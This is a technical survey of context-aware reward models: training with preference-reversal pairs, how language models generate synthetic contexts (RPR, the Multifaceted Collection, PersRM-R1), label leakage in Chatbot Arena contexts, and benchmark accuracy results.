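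Written reasoning seems to improve a judge's verdicts. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a judge that ranks answers by a stated principle. Its accuracy on their benchmark fell from 81.9% to 73.9% when they turned off the written reasoning. The explanations are weaker evidence of how the judge decided, because RM-R1's +1 and −1 rewards depend only on the verdict. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that without explicit criteria, generative judges often invent criticisms to justify a biased choice.

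### Why preference reversals make the context matter

To train a scalar model with contexts, developers add z to the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty, or loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, z, y_w) − r(x, z, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer that people prefer in context z and y_l is the other answer. This formula doesn't by itself make the model use the context. Suppose the context reverses the usual preference in only 10% of comparisons. A model that ignores it can be right 90% of the time and reach an average loss of 0.33, well below the 0.69 of a coin toss. It gains relatively little by learning to use the context.

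A reversal pair removes this easy solution. It consists of two examples with the same prompt and answers, where A is better in context z_A and B is better in context z_B. If the score ignores the context, the gap d = r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the same in both examples, and their average loss is

½ [−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)].

The slope of this curve is ½ [σ(d) − σ(−d)], which is negative for d below 0 and positive for d above 0. The loss is therefore lowest at d = 0, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 per example. Accuracy there is at chance level. Any other fixed gap gets one example right and the other wrong, at a higher cost:

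| Gap A − B in context z_A | Gap A − B in context z_B | Average loss | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | Chance |
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.55 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.05 | 2 of 2 |

Only a score that depends on the context can bring the average loss below 0.69. But a model can depend on the context without interpreting it properly. In the pizza example, the criterion about economic impact shares its key word with answer B, so matching words would be enough to identify the right answer. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they made the preferences rather easy to judge once the context is known, to avoid invalid or ambiguous examples.

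Wang and Zhao's team found a clear case of such a shortcut in reward models that are given a user's earlier comparisons as context. On one dataset, adding these comparisons raised a model's training accuracy from 48.44% to 97.06%, so the model was using them. The team then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the context, which should describe a user with the opposite tastes. On average, only 14.05% of the previously correct predictions changed. They suggest that the models relied on other clues, such as the questions a user had asked before.

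*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a finer version of this test. The test reverses a chosen fraction of the example preferences, from none to all, and checks whether the same fraction of the model's new verdicts follows the reversed preference. A similar check for written contexts would use criteria that share no distinctive words with the answers.

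### How Pitis and colleagues trained their model

Pitis and colleagues started with Mistral RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had already trained on public preference data. They used low-rank finetuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 is the product of a 4,096 × 16 table and a 16 × 4,096 table, so it has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original table. They applied the corrections to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, such as the context and the answer.

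The training data contained 33,667 examples:

| Source | Examples | Context |
|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | 10,167 | A criterion for this pair of answers |
| RPR scenarios | 10,167 | A scenario for this pair of answers |
| UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset | 13,333 | A generic phrase chosen at random |

Training made one pass through these examples, two at a time, and took about eight hours on a single A100, a graphics processor designed for AI work. The researchers also used the same settings to train a smaller, 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma.

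Pitis and colleagues took one half of each reversal pair at random, so the model never received both criteria for the pizza essay. The argument about the loss still holds on average, because chance decides which answer wins and the winner can't be predicted from the answers alone. If the researchers had always taken the first half, the model might have learned to recognize a stylistic habit in GPT-4 Turbo's first answers. A model could also memorize the winner for each prompt, but it has little opportunity to do so in one pass through the data.

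The criteria and scenarios datasets use the same prompts and answers, so each prompt appears twice in training. If the random choices in the two datasets were independent, about half of the prompts had one winner under the criterion and the other under the scenario, which would have given the model several thousand real reversals.

UltraFeedback has no stated contexts, so Pitis and colleagues added generic ones such as "Overall quality", "The Assistant is a state-of-the-art chatbot" and "N/A". They don't explain this choice, but a plausible purpose is to preserve the model's ability to judge ordinary quality. Reversal pairs teach the model to follow a specific context but contain no information about which answer is better in general, so a model trained only on them could lose some of that ability. The generic phrases pair an uninformative context with ordinary preferences, and their varied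 wording makes it harder for the model to depend on any one phrase.

The generic phrases may also keep the model from learning to disregard general quality whenever a context is present, which could happen if the UltraFeedback examples had no context. Pitis and colleagues tried several other mixtures of training data, but none removed only UltraFeedback or only the generic phrases, so the contribution of each is unknown.

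### From instructable reward models to rubrics and principles

Researchers had steered reward models with text before. According to Yu and colleagues, in 2023 SALMON introduced "instructable reward models", which score answers by explicit instructions. Its developers released the language model they had trained with these scores but not the reward model or its synthetic data, so others couldn't easily test how well the reward model handled new instructions.

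Personalized Soups (2023) divides preferences into several dimensions and trains a separate reward model for each, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *P-GenRM*. This makes each dimension easy to control, but adding a dimension requires another model. Prometheus 2 instead accepts new criteria as text. However, Pitis and colleagues found that in its associated preference data, the same answer usually won with or without the criterion, and they designed the RPR datasets to avoid this.

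Later systems accept a wider range of instructions. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that takes any rubric and returns an explanation with either a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers, or a true-or-false verdict. They sampled 20,000 examples from a pool of over 4 million and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write the explanations. They removed examples where DeepSeek-R1's verdict was wrong, which left about 14,000. They then removed those that a small model solved five times out of five, leaving about 4,000.

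This filtering selects difficult examples, but they don't necessarily depend on the rubric. For comparisons between two answers, the researchers took labels from existing datasets and then added rubrics from templates, so a judge could often learn to predict the labels without using the rubric.

Yu and colleagues built a dataset in which answers are ranked by how well they follow a stated principle. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 for testing. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow a given principle. Four other models ranked the answers by that principle, and an algorithm kept the parts of the ranking on which most of the four agreed. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists of answers for training, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

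Removing the principles from both training and testing lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 67.4%. The lower score is still well above chance, which is what a model without context would score on reversal pairs. The score is likely this high because stronger language models write better answers under almost any principle, so general quality predicts much of the ranking.

The training method had an even larger effect. Yu and colleagues rewarded their judge for rankings close to the agreed one, with bigger penalties for swapping answers of very different quality. When they instead trained it to imitate finished assessments, its accuracy was 62.3%, lower than the 71.3% it scored before training. They attribute the drop to memorization.

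These systems need someone to supply the standard, whereas RM-R1 has no separate input for context and writes its own rubric. It first classifies the prompt as a reasoning task or a chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem and checks the answers against its solution. For a chat, it writes criteria, assigns weights and justifies them. Given only the troponin question, it has to guess who is asking. A sentence such as "I am the cardiologist on call" in the prompt can inform the rubric, but RM-R1's training includes nothing like reversal pairs to ensure that it does.

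The quality of self-written criteria is a weak point. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compared principles that judges wrote themselves with a filtered set. On hard chat comparisons, the filtered principles raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.8% for one judge and from 64.0% to 68.0% for another. The filter kept principles that had led to correct verdicts, so some improvement was to be expected. Still, the result suggests that choosing the right principles is a separate skill from applying them, much as inferring a context is separate from predicting a preference within it.

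*AdaPRA* (2026) extends rubric-based judging to AI agents that carry out long data science tasks. Its judge takes rubrics as input and can revise them during the task. This could help when a rubric overlooks a problem, but the judge would need to leave a user's stated preference unchanged.

### Text contexts and learned user vectors

Some methods represent a user with numbers instead of text. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a hidden vector for each user and gives it to the reward model as an extra input. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few learned prototypes, so a user could be 70% one prototype and 30% another. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains an additional module to predict a group's preferences from a few examples.

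Text is easier to inspect than a vector. A patient who reads "The user is a clinician" can correct it, but could not do the same with several hundred numbers. Wang and Zhao's team add that a single vector may lose fine details, and that language models trained mainly on text may struggle to use it. But a vector can capture tastes that a person has never put into words, such as a consistent preference for a tone they can't describe.

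A text context works immediately for a new user, who only has to write a sentence. Personalized reward models generally depend on a persistent user identifier or a record of earlier interactions, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes, and a new user has neither. Methods that infer a vector from examples can handle new users after a few comparisons, but those few may not represent their preferences well.

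P-GenRM writes a description of the user and a weighted rubric for the current situation, since the same person may want short answers while driving and expressive ones at home. It then averages scores from several such rubrics and adds scores based on the preferences of similar users. Zhang and colleagues report that this step improves results by about 3%. For the troponin question, however, the similar users could include clinicians who share the patient's taste in tone but need different information.

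Writing samples can also serve as context. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained a judge to analyze one or a few texts by a user and give higher scores to answers in a similar style. Their training data treated other texts by the same author as good matches and texts by different authors as poor ones. This approach suits a writing assistant, but people don't always want answers in their own style. A patient who writes informally may still want a formal medical explanation.

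Wang and Zhao's team keep a user's comparisons as the source of information but store them in a small, temporary set of the model's weights, W. If k⁺ and k⁻ represent the chosen and rejected answers in one comparison, the update is

W_new = W_old + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where v is derived from the weights that produce the reward, η sets the size of the step and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The update pushes the scores of answers similar to the chosen one upward and those of answers similar to the rejected one downward. Swapping the two labels reverses its sign, so the direction of the preference is built into the calculation. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier methods in their tests. It can adapt to each user without a full round of training, but the stored preferences are as unreadable as a user vector.

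The approaches also need different training data. A vector method needs several comparisons from each of many users, each labeled with the user who made it, but the users don't have to explain their choices. A text-based model can learn from synthetic examples or examples from unrelated people, as long as each example includes a context and the contexts often change which answer is better. Ordinary preference datasets rarely include such contexts.

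## How do language models write the contexts used for training?

When Pitis and colleagues began their work, no open preference dataset had contexts that strongly determined which answer was preferred. Collecting one from people would have required readers with different needs for every prompt, and answers that suited each of them. Instead, they had GPT-4 Turbo write both the contexts and the answers. This let them build in preference reversals, but it also made the examples more clear-cut than most real disagreements.

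### Choosing prompts and criteria

Pitis and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback and removed those annotated as having an explicitly correct answer, which left 42,000. If a prompt asks for 17 times 23, almost every reader would prefer the answer 391, so no sensible pair of contexts could reverse the preference. The prompts are mostly in English, and each conversation consists of one message and one answer. The data therefore don't include users who add context in later messages, such as a patient who asks about troponin and mentions the hospital letter only in a third message.

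GPT-4 Turbo received one prompt at a time and had to invent two criteria and two answers for it. To keep it from repeating the same few ideas, Pitis and colleagues used a list of 40 categories, which included factual accuracy, economic feasibility, humor and cultural sensitivity. For each prompt they sampled seven categories, dropped the one GPT-4 Turbo had chosen most often so far, and supplied the other six. GPT-4 had written the list, which was meant to cover every dimension of taste without overlaps, though "Creativity and Originality" and "Innovativeness" are hard to tell apart.

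Each criterion had to be much narrower than its category. "Provides comments to explain the code" was acceptable, but "Provides a detailed response" was not. The two criteria also had to be orthogonal, meaning they concern different qualities, not opposite ends of the same one. If one criterion favored short answers and the other long answers, a judge could get both comparisons right by counting words. The pizza criteria (nutrition and history versus economics) require the judge to look for different content.

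The instructions contained five requirements, and the first row of the table below combines two of them. Pitis and colleagues don't explain every requirement, so the middle column gives the likely reasons.

| Requirement | Problem it prevents | In the pizza example |
|---|---|---|
| Each criterion clearly favors a different answer | Labels that people would dispute | Nutrition and history favor answer A, and economics favors answer B |
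| A fair share of people might adopt either criterion | Contrived standards, such as counting commas | A nutrition student and a business student could both send this prompt |
| Both answers are of high quality | One answer that wins in every context | Both are fluent, but neither is a five-paragraph essay |
| The prompt is natural and complete | Prompts that depend on a missing document | The request makes sense on its own |

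The published example breaks the rule about quality because each one-paragraph answer ends by announcing what the essay will cover. The label is still sound because each context favors the intended answer, but a real student would probably reject both answers.

The requirement about a fair share of people depends on one model's estimate of how a reasonable person would judge an answer. No survey measured how many people would judge a pizza essay by its economics, for example. The finished data include both criteria for every prompt, even if one is rare in practice. A reward model can learn from these data how to judge within a context, but not how common each context is, which is p(z | x) in the error bound.

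GPT-4 Turbo also picked an extra criterion for each answer from the unused categories, so that the two answers would seem to come from different language models. As a useful side effect, the answers differ in several ways, and the context determines which difference matters.

The comparisons are easy because GPT-4 Turbo wrote each answer to satisfy one criterion. In ordinary use, both candidates may come from the same policy and differ only slightly on the quality the user cares about. Easy cases are acceptable in a test set because they have the clear labels that Pitis and colleagues wanted, and a model that fails one has clearly failed to use the context. They are a bigger drawback in training data because they give the model little practice with close calls.

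### Filtering the criteria and writing the scenarios

GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed every proposal against the five requirements. Pitis and colleagues told it that most proposals were invalid and that it should reject doubtful ones. It had to reason about each requirement before deciding whether the proposal met it, and it rejected any proposal that failed one. About 32,000 pairs remained, or 76% of the original number, which is a high pass rate given that the model had been told to expect mostly failures.

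This review is weaker than an independent check. The same model wrote and reviewed the proposals, so it could miss the same problem twice, as it apparently did with the pizza essays. During the review, the model also had the intended winner under each criterion and only had to confirm it. RewardAnything used a more independent check, in which four models ranked other models' answers.

GPT-4 Turbo then wrote the scenarios from the prompt, one criterion and both answers, with the preferred answer marked. It described, in at most 100 words, a situation in which someone might plausibly send the prompt and care about the criterion, then criticized and revised its draft. The scenario had to be specific and make sense without further information.

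The context also had to imply the criterion without stating it, or it would just be a longer version of the criterion. For example, "I am the cardiologist on call" implies that technical detail is welcome. Adding "and I want technical detail" would leave the judge nothing to infer.

GPT-4 Turbo then filtered the scenarios by checking whether the intended answer would clearly win and whether the situation was realistic. It did not check whether they followed the rule against stating the criterion. The filter may even have favored scenarios that broke this rule, because the intended answer wins most clearly when the scenario states what to look for. Both pizza scenarios come close to stating the criterion; the business student, for example, wants to highlight economic benefits.

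Pitis and colleagues discarded a whole pair if either half failed at any step. This left 10,167 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, about 35% of the 32,000 pairs that had passed the criteria filter. The training and test sets have no prompts in common. If the two scenarios in a pair passed or failed independently, each had about a 59% chance of passing, because 0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35. The researchers then reduced the criteria dataset to the same pairs.

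The filters have an effect similar to discarding contested pairs from human data. They favor examples in which the context clearly determines which answer is better and remove those in which it would only slightly shift the preference. For many real users, the context may have only that slight effect. A patient, for example, might slightly prefer the plain troponin answer and still find the clinical one useful.

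### How the researchers checked the labels

Pitis and colleagues tested the labels by judging 100 comparisons from each dataset themselves, using different random prompts for the criteria and the scenarios. They judged blind, with the order of the answers and the choice of context randomized. Their judgements matched the labels in 97% of the criteria comparisons (95% confidence interval 93.7% to 100%) and 95% of the scenario comparisons (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 99.3%).

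These results show that a careful reader given the context can usually recover the label. Agreement is far above the 65% that older work found for ordinary preference pairs, but stating the context explains only part of the difference. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote each answer to be preferred in one of the contexts, whereas ordinary answers may not differ in any relevant way. To isolate the effect of context, researchers would need people to judge the same ordinary pairs with and without a stated context.

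The judges had also designed the dataset, so they knew that each context was supposed to match one answer. They could look for that match instead of considering which answer they would want in that situation. Outsiders might agree with the labels less often. The samples are also too small to rule out rare faults. If a fault affects 1 in 100 examples, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none.

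If all the mismatches were labeling errors, about 60 of the 2,000 criteria comparisons and 100 of the 2,000 scenario comparisons in the test set would have the wrong winner. A reward model with accuracy above about 97% on criteria or 95% on scenarios would then be reproducing some of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes, so a higher score would no longer mean closer agreement with people.

The check also doesn't show whether anyone sends these prompts in these situations, or whether either answer would satisfy them. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic preferences may not match every user's perspective, and they call for more open datasets with contexts, preferably from people. They argue for using synthetic data in the meantime because it measures a basic ability that any context-aware reward model needs. A model that can't tell which pizza essay discusses economics is unlikely to handle subtler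 requests.

### Writing several system messages for each instruction

People usually want several things at once, while an RPR criterion names only one or two. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) created contexts that combine preferences, written as system messages (text that a developer or app places before a conversation to guide the assistant's behavior). Their dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, has three system messages for each of about 66,000 instructions, or 197,000 in total. They built it mainly to train a language model to follow such messages, but also used it to train a reward model.

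Lee and colleagues described 107 values by hand and grouped them under four dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo received a random combination of these values as an example and wrote a new combination that suited the task. It did this three times, turned each new combination into a system message, and wrote an answer to fit each message. For example, a system message for the task of writing a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings describes a programming mentor who goes straight to code, assumes that the audience knows the basics, offers several solutions and respects a code of ethics.

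The four dimensions help the model write suitable preferences. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences freely for ten instructions, the results were more specific to the topic but often unsuitable. For a math problem that involved apples, it wrote a preference for nutritional benefits. For a programming task, it wrote a "preference" that specified the correct solution, which turned the context into an answer. The researchers explain that the model has to imagine what a user would want, when its usual role is to answer. Ten examples are too few to estimate how often the model writes unsuitable preferences.

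To form a preference pair, Lee and colleagues took one system message and labelled the answer written for it as the winner and one of the two answers written for the other messages as the loser. No one has to compare the answers, but the method assumes that the answer written for a message always suits it better than the others do. If two messages for the troponin question both specify plain language and practical advice, and differ only in tone, either answer might suit either reader. Pitis and colleagues at least had GPT-4 Turbo confirm that the intended answer would clearly win.

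A human check of a related test set suggests that answers don't always follow their system messages. Lee and colleagues created 945 test examples by a similar process and had nine annotators review them. The annotators rated 70% of the answers as good, 23.7% as following the instruction but not the system message, and 6.3% as poor. The researchers removed only 24 examples, so most of the answers with reported problems stayed in the test set. These figures make the assumption behind the preference labels less secure, but they don't translate directly into wrong labels, since an answer can neglect part of its message and still fit it better than an answer written for a different message.

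Lee and colleagues relied on automatic checks for the training data. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4 Turbo, rated a sample of 20,000 system messages from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for relevance and specificity and 4.01 for coherence and naturalness. A safety classifier labeled 99.2% of the examples as safe. None of these checks compared the winning and losing answers. The researchers say that people could not feasibly review the whole dataset, and they cite the performance of the model trained on it as a sign of quality. This evidence is indirect because training can succeed even when a fair share of the examples is flawed.

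An RPR criterion is easy to check but narrower than what most people want. A system message with four preferences, as in the other dataset, is closer to a real request, but it is harder to decide which answer is better when each satisfies some of the preferences.

### Building pairs around real writing

In the data for PersRM-R1, which judges writing style, each context is a text by a real person. Li and colleagues used news articles by 50 authors and a second collection of emails, essays, blogs and other texts by 21 authors. Language models write only the reasoning that explains each comparison and some of the answers.

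Besides other texts by the same author, the matching answers include the author's texts with five or six words replaced by synonyms. Besides texts by other authors, the mismatched answers include some from a language model, which writes either in a random style or in imitation of the author. To check that these groups differ, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rate how similar 300 examples from each group were to the author's writing:

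| Source of the answer | Use in training | Average similarity, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Another text by the same author | Match | 9.41 |
| Text with a few synonyms | Match | 9.39 |
| Language model imitating the author | Mismatch | 5.89 |
| Text by another author | Mismatch | 3.86 |
| Language model in a random style | Mismatch | 2.41 |

The ratings separate the matches from the mismatches, but no human judges confirmed them. Surprisingly, different texts by the same author scored as high as texts with only a few words changed. GPT-4o's ratings may reflect shared subject matter as well as style, especially if a journalist wrote repeatedly about the same industry.

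The imitations are the most useful mismatches and also the riskiest. Li and colleagues include them because current language models imitate personal style imperfectly, so the judge has to detect small differences. But they label every imitation a mismatch, however good it is, and some of these labels will become wrong as language models improve. The judge could also learn to detect machine-written text, since people wrote all the original texts and the matches with synonyms stay very close to them. That would help little in training a policy, whose answers are all machine-written.

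The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an open language model, then compared the answers in each pair, explained its reasoning and scored both from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues discarded explanations that favored the wrong answer. Because the same model had helped create the pairs, this step has the same weakness as the RPR filters. It removes difficult comparisons along with mislabelled ones. The training set contains about 17,200 pairs from 63 authors, none of whom appears in the test sets.

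Authorship is a more reliable basis for these pairs than a language model's guess about what an invented person would like, but it doesn't show which answer the author would choose. Some matching texts respond to a different prompt. The judge therefore learns to recognize a style, but few examples train it to weigh style against whether the answer addresses the question.

### Explaining a choice after the fact

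Large datasets of real human choices already exist, and developers could have a language model add the missing contexts. Pitis and colleagues tried this with 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In one method, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better answer without being given the visitor's vote and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. In the other, it was given the vote and wrote the criterion that the visitor had probably used.

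If the language model sees the vote when it writes the context, it can leak the label into the context. Suppose a visitor chose the plain troponin answer. "Explains the result to someone without medical training" is a plausible reason that would also apply to other answers, but "Urges the reader to get medical help" may only describe the winner. Pitis and colleagues asked for specific criteria that most people would find reasonable, and they didn't allow a criterion to answer any part of the prompt. These rules exclude "The preferred response is B", but the criterion about medical help would probably pass.

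Leakage can make random choices look predictable. Suppose 1,000 visitors choose between the troponin answers by tossing a coin. Without further information, no judge can expect to predict more than half of the choices. But a language model that sees each result could write a criterion that describes a feature of the chosen answer, and a judge with that criterion could get every choice right, even though the visitors had no preferences.

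The results for Chatbot Arena show how much the vote matters:

| Judge | No context | Writer did not see the vote | Writer saw the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, before context training | 77.6% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Context-aware model | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |

The context-aware model was 12.8 percentage points more accurate when the criterion's writer had seen the vote than when the writer had not. Some of this gain may be legitimate, because if GPT-4 Turbo would have preferred the clinical answer, the vote corrects its assumption about who was asking. The rest may come from leaked labels, and the experiment can't separate the two. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that these contexts contain privileged information. The 90.9% accuracy therefore doesn't estimate how well the model would predict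 a new user's unseen choice.

Hiding the vote prevents this leak, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote each criterion to justify its own verdict, so the criteria reflect its opinion instead. That may explain why its accuracy as a judge rose from 72.0% to 77.1%. It compared the answers side by side when writing the criterion but scored them separately as the judge, so the criterion could have carried the result of the comparison into the scores.

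Leaked labels do less harm in training than in testing. If the criterion is "Urges the reader to get medical help", the plain answer should win, so the example correctly teaches the model to apply a criterion. But the model may again learn to match words. That may fail with real users, who often describe themselves instead of the answer they want. "I don't understand this letter" may share no words with the most helpful answer. The RPR scenarios carry a similar risk, because GPT-4 Turbo was given both answers and the intended winner when it wrote the scenarios.

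A safer method is to infer a context from some of a person's choices and test it on other choices. A profile based on earlier prompts can't include the labels for new ones, but it can still describe preferences that the person doesn't have. For example, to create their five user profiles, Pitis and colleagues drew 20 sets of 20 comparisons from the RPR training data and assigned the winners at random. GPT-4 Turbo still inferred a user profile from each set.

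The published profiles describe recognizable tastes, although no person made the choices behind them. One profile describes a user who likes stories and poetic language but wants brevity in technical matters. The model may have been reconciling conflicting choices. The profiles do have some basis in the data, because each random winner satisfied a particular criterion and a profile can summarize those criteria. But if a language model can write a convincing profile from random choices, then a convincing explanation of a real person's choices is weak evidence that the model found that person's reasons.

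Pitis and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo play each of the 20 users and judge 40 comparisons twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. They dropped four profiles for which the two rounds agreed less than 80% of the time. From the other 16, they chose five that led to clearly different judgements, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the whole RPR test set for each. A reward model's accuracy on these labels measures how often it agrees with GPT-4 Turbo about what such a user would want.

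## How much does a stated context improve judgements, and do models follow it?

A reward model trained on preference reversals can follow a short, relevant context almost without error. Models do worse when the context is a long profile or asks for something other than a good answer. Contexts also help much less when predicting the choices of real people who never gave their reasons.

### Accuracy on synthetic contexts

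Pitis and colleagues tested their context-aware model against Mistral RM, the reward model it started from, and several other models. In the RPR test set, each answer is preferred in one context and rejected in the other, so judging general quality doesn't help a model pick the right one. Without a context, every model scored between 49% and 53%. The table below gives the percentage of labels each model matched with the context.

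| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware model (7B) | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Mistral RM, its base (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| UltraRM, another reward model (13B) | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 79.9 | 67.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

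Mistral RM already scored 86.7% on criteria without RPR training, so it had some ability to use contexts. Further training raised its score to 98.5% on criteria and from 74.9% to 96.2% on scenarios. The new scores are slightly higher than the researchers' own agreement with the labels, so the RPR test can't measure much further progress.

The same process generated the training and test examples, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that process. Multifaceted Bench is a better check because the model was not trained on its data. Pitis and colleagues created the 918 comparisons by pairing answers that Lee and colleagues had collected for the same prompt under different system messages. The context-aware model scored 78.7% with the system message, almost 11 points above its base model. Without the system message, it scored 51.7%. Its accuracy is lower here than on RPR, probably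 because each system message combines several preferences and the labels are less reliable.

Random tie-breaking makes GPT-4 Turbo's results understate its ability. If it ranked every untied pair correctly, ties on about 20% of the criteria comparisons would explain its 90.1% accuracy there, and ties on about half of the scenario comparisons would explain its 74.8%. The paper doesn't report the number of ties.

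The user profiles provide more evidence of this handicap. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set for five invented users by comparing the answers side by side. When it later scored the answers one at a time, it matched only 73.8% of its own labels. The context-aware model matched 80.3% and Llama 3 70B Instruct 79.6%. Since GPT-4 Turbo interpreted the profiles both times, the scoring method probably explains much of the shortfall. Llama 3 70B Instruct is a fairer comparison because its weighted ratings rarely tie. The context-aware model scored 6 points higher than Llama on criteria, 15 on scenarios and 10 on Multifaceted Bench, but less than 1 point higher on profiles.

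Profiles were harder to apply than criteria or scenarios, but they could still change the model's default preferences. Without a profile, the context-aware model matched 78.0% of the labels for a user who wants direct, factual answers and only 31.3% for one who likes stories and metaphors. With the profiles, it matched 91.8% and 81.5%. Its weakest result was 67.2%, for a user who wants practicality, cultural sensitivity, privacy, humor and a good story. When a profile lists this many preferences, it is unclear which should decide a particular comparison.

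### Which training data made the difference

Pitis and colleagues also trained Mistral RM on other data mixtures. One source was the Preference Collection, a dataset associated with Prometheus 2 in which the same answer usually wins with or without the criterion. In the table, an asterisk means the model had trained on the same kind of data as the test. The last column uses the criteria that GPT-4 Turbo wrote after seeing the Chatbot Arena visitor's vote.

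| Training data | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena, vote seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| Preference Collection | 90.8 | 79.8 | 64.1 | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted Collection, UltraFeedback | 93.1 | 86.1 | 84.7* | 86.2 | 88.3 |
| RPR, UltraFeedback | 98.5* | 96.2* | 78.7 | 87.1 | 90.9 |
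| All four sources | 98.3* | 96.2* | 86.3* | 87.4 | 92.1 |

Every example in the Preference Collection has a criterion, yet training on 40,000 of them lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%. This fits the earlier argument that a model gains little from using a context that rarely changes the winner. But the same training raised accuracy on RPR by 4 to 5 points, so the model still used contexts to some extent.

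Adding training data in which the context matters improved results on both datasets. The RPR mixture raised accuracy on Multifaceted Bench by 10.8 points, and the mixture with the Multifaceted Collection raised accuracy on RPR scenarios by 11.2 points. The second mixture also included Preference Collection examples, which may account for part of its gain. These gains suggest the models learned a skill that transfers between datasets, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote both RPR and the Multifaceted Collection, so the models may also have learned features of its writing.

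On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, all four mixtures scored between 86.2% and 87.4%, so reversal data showed no clear advantage over other data with contexts.

The same RPR training made the smaller Gemma model much better at using a context but improved its general judgement much less. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 96.8% on criteria, from 65.5% to 90.9% on scenarios and from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench. On all three tests, it beat Mistral RM, which is more than three times its size but had no RPR training. Mistral RM remained ahead on RewardBench (83.3% against 78.6%) and on HHH (90.5% against 76.0%), a set of human judgements about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

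### Smaller gains on existing preference data

RPR shows how much a context can help when it determines which answer wins. Ordinary comparisons leave less room for improvement because a model can already predict many of them from the answers' general quality. For HHH and RewardBench, Pitis and colleagues wrote one context for each category of examples. The context for honesty, for instance, describes the assistant as honest about its shortcomings.

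With these contexts, the context-aware model rose from 88.7% to 91.9% on HHH and from 83.8% to 87.1% on RewardBench. Mistral RM gained about half as much (89.1% to 90.5%, and 81.8% to 83.3%). HHH has only 222 comparisons, so the context-aware model's gain comes from about seven of them. The RewardBench result is more reliable because it covers 2,985 comparisons. These contexts describe the standard each dataset's creators used to judge answers. They resemble a developer's instructions for an app more than a user's account of their own situation.

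Chatbot Arena is a harder test because its labels come from visitors whose reasons nobody recorded. Adding a criterion that GPT-4 Turbo predicted without access to the vote raised the context-aware model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%, well within the range of chance. Mistral RM gained slightly more and was slightly more accurate with the criterion, so training on RPR brought no visible benefit here.

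Weaker judges gained more from the same guesses. For example, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B without instruction training rose from 60.6% to 69.0%. The guessed criterion may have revealed GPT-4 Turbo's own verdict to these judges. If so, guessed contexts can't raise accuracy much beyond GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at predicting the visitors' choices.

The context-aware model reached 90.9% when the criterion's writer had seen the vote, so this figure doesn't show how well it would predict unseen choices. The figure is still useful for comparing models, because they all received the same criteria, with the same leaked information. The context-aware model's 5-point lead over Mistral RM suggests that it makes better use of a criterion.

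### Criteria that ask for nonsense or bad answers

On RPR, a model chooses between two good qualities. To test what happens when the context conflicts with general quality, Pitis and colleagues also added two unusual criteria to Chatbot Arena and Preference Bench, the test set for the Preference Collection.

The nonsense criterion calls for a nonsensical response and a random rating, so a model that follows it should match the original labels 50% of the time. The negative criterion calls for examples of bad answers and requires higher ratings for them, so a model that follows it should reverse its usual verdicts. A model that matches 77% of the labels without a context would match 23% after a complete reversal.

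| Model | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena (ideal 50) | Nonsense, Preference Bench (ideal 50) | Negative, Chatbot Arena (lower is better) | Negative, Preference Bench (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 66.7 | 80.8 | 64.8 | 50.5 |
| Context-aware model | 53.5 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 29.3 |
| Prometheus 2 | 68.5 | 87.6 | 61.8 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 86.5 |
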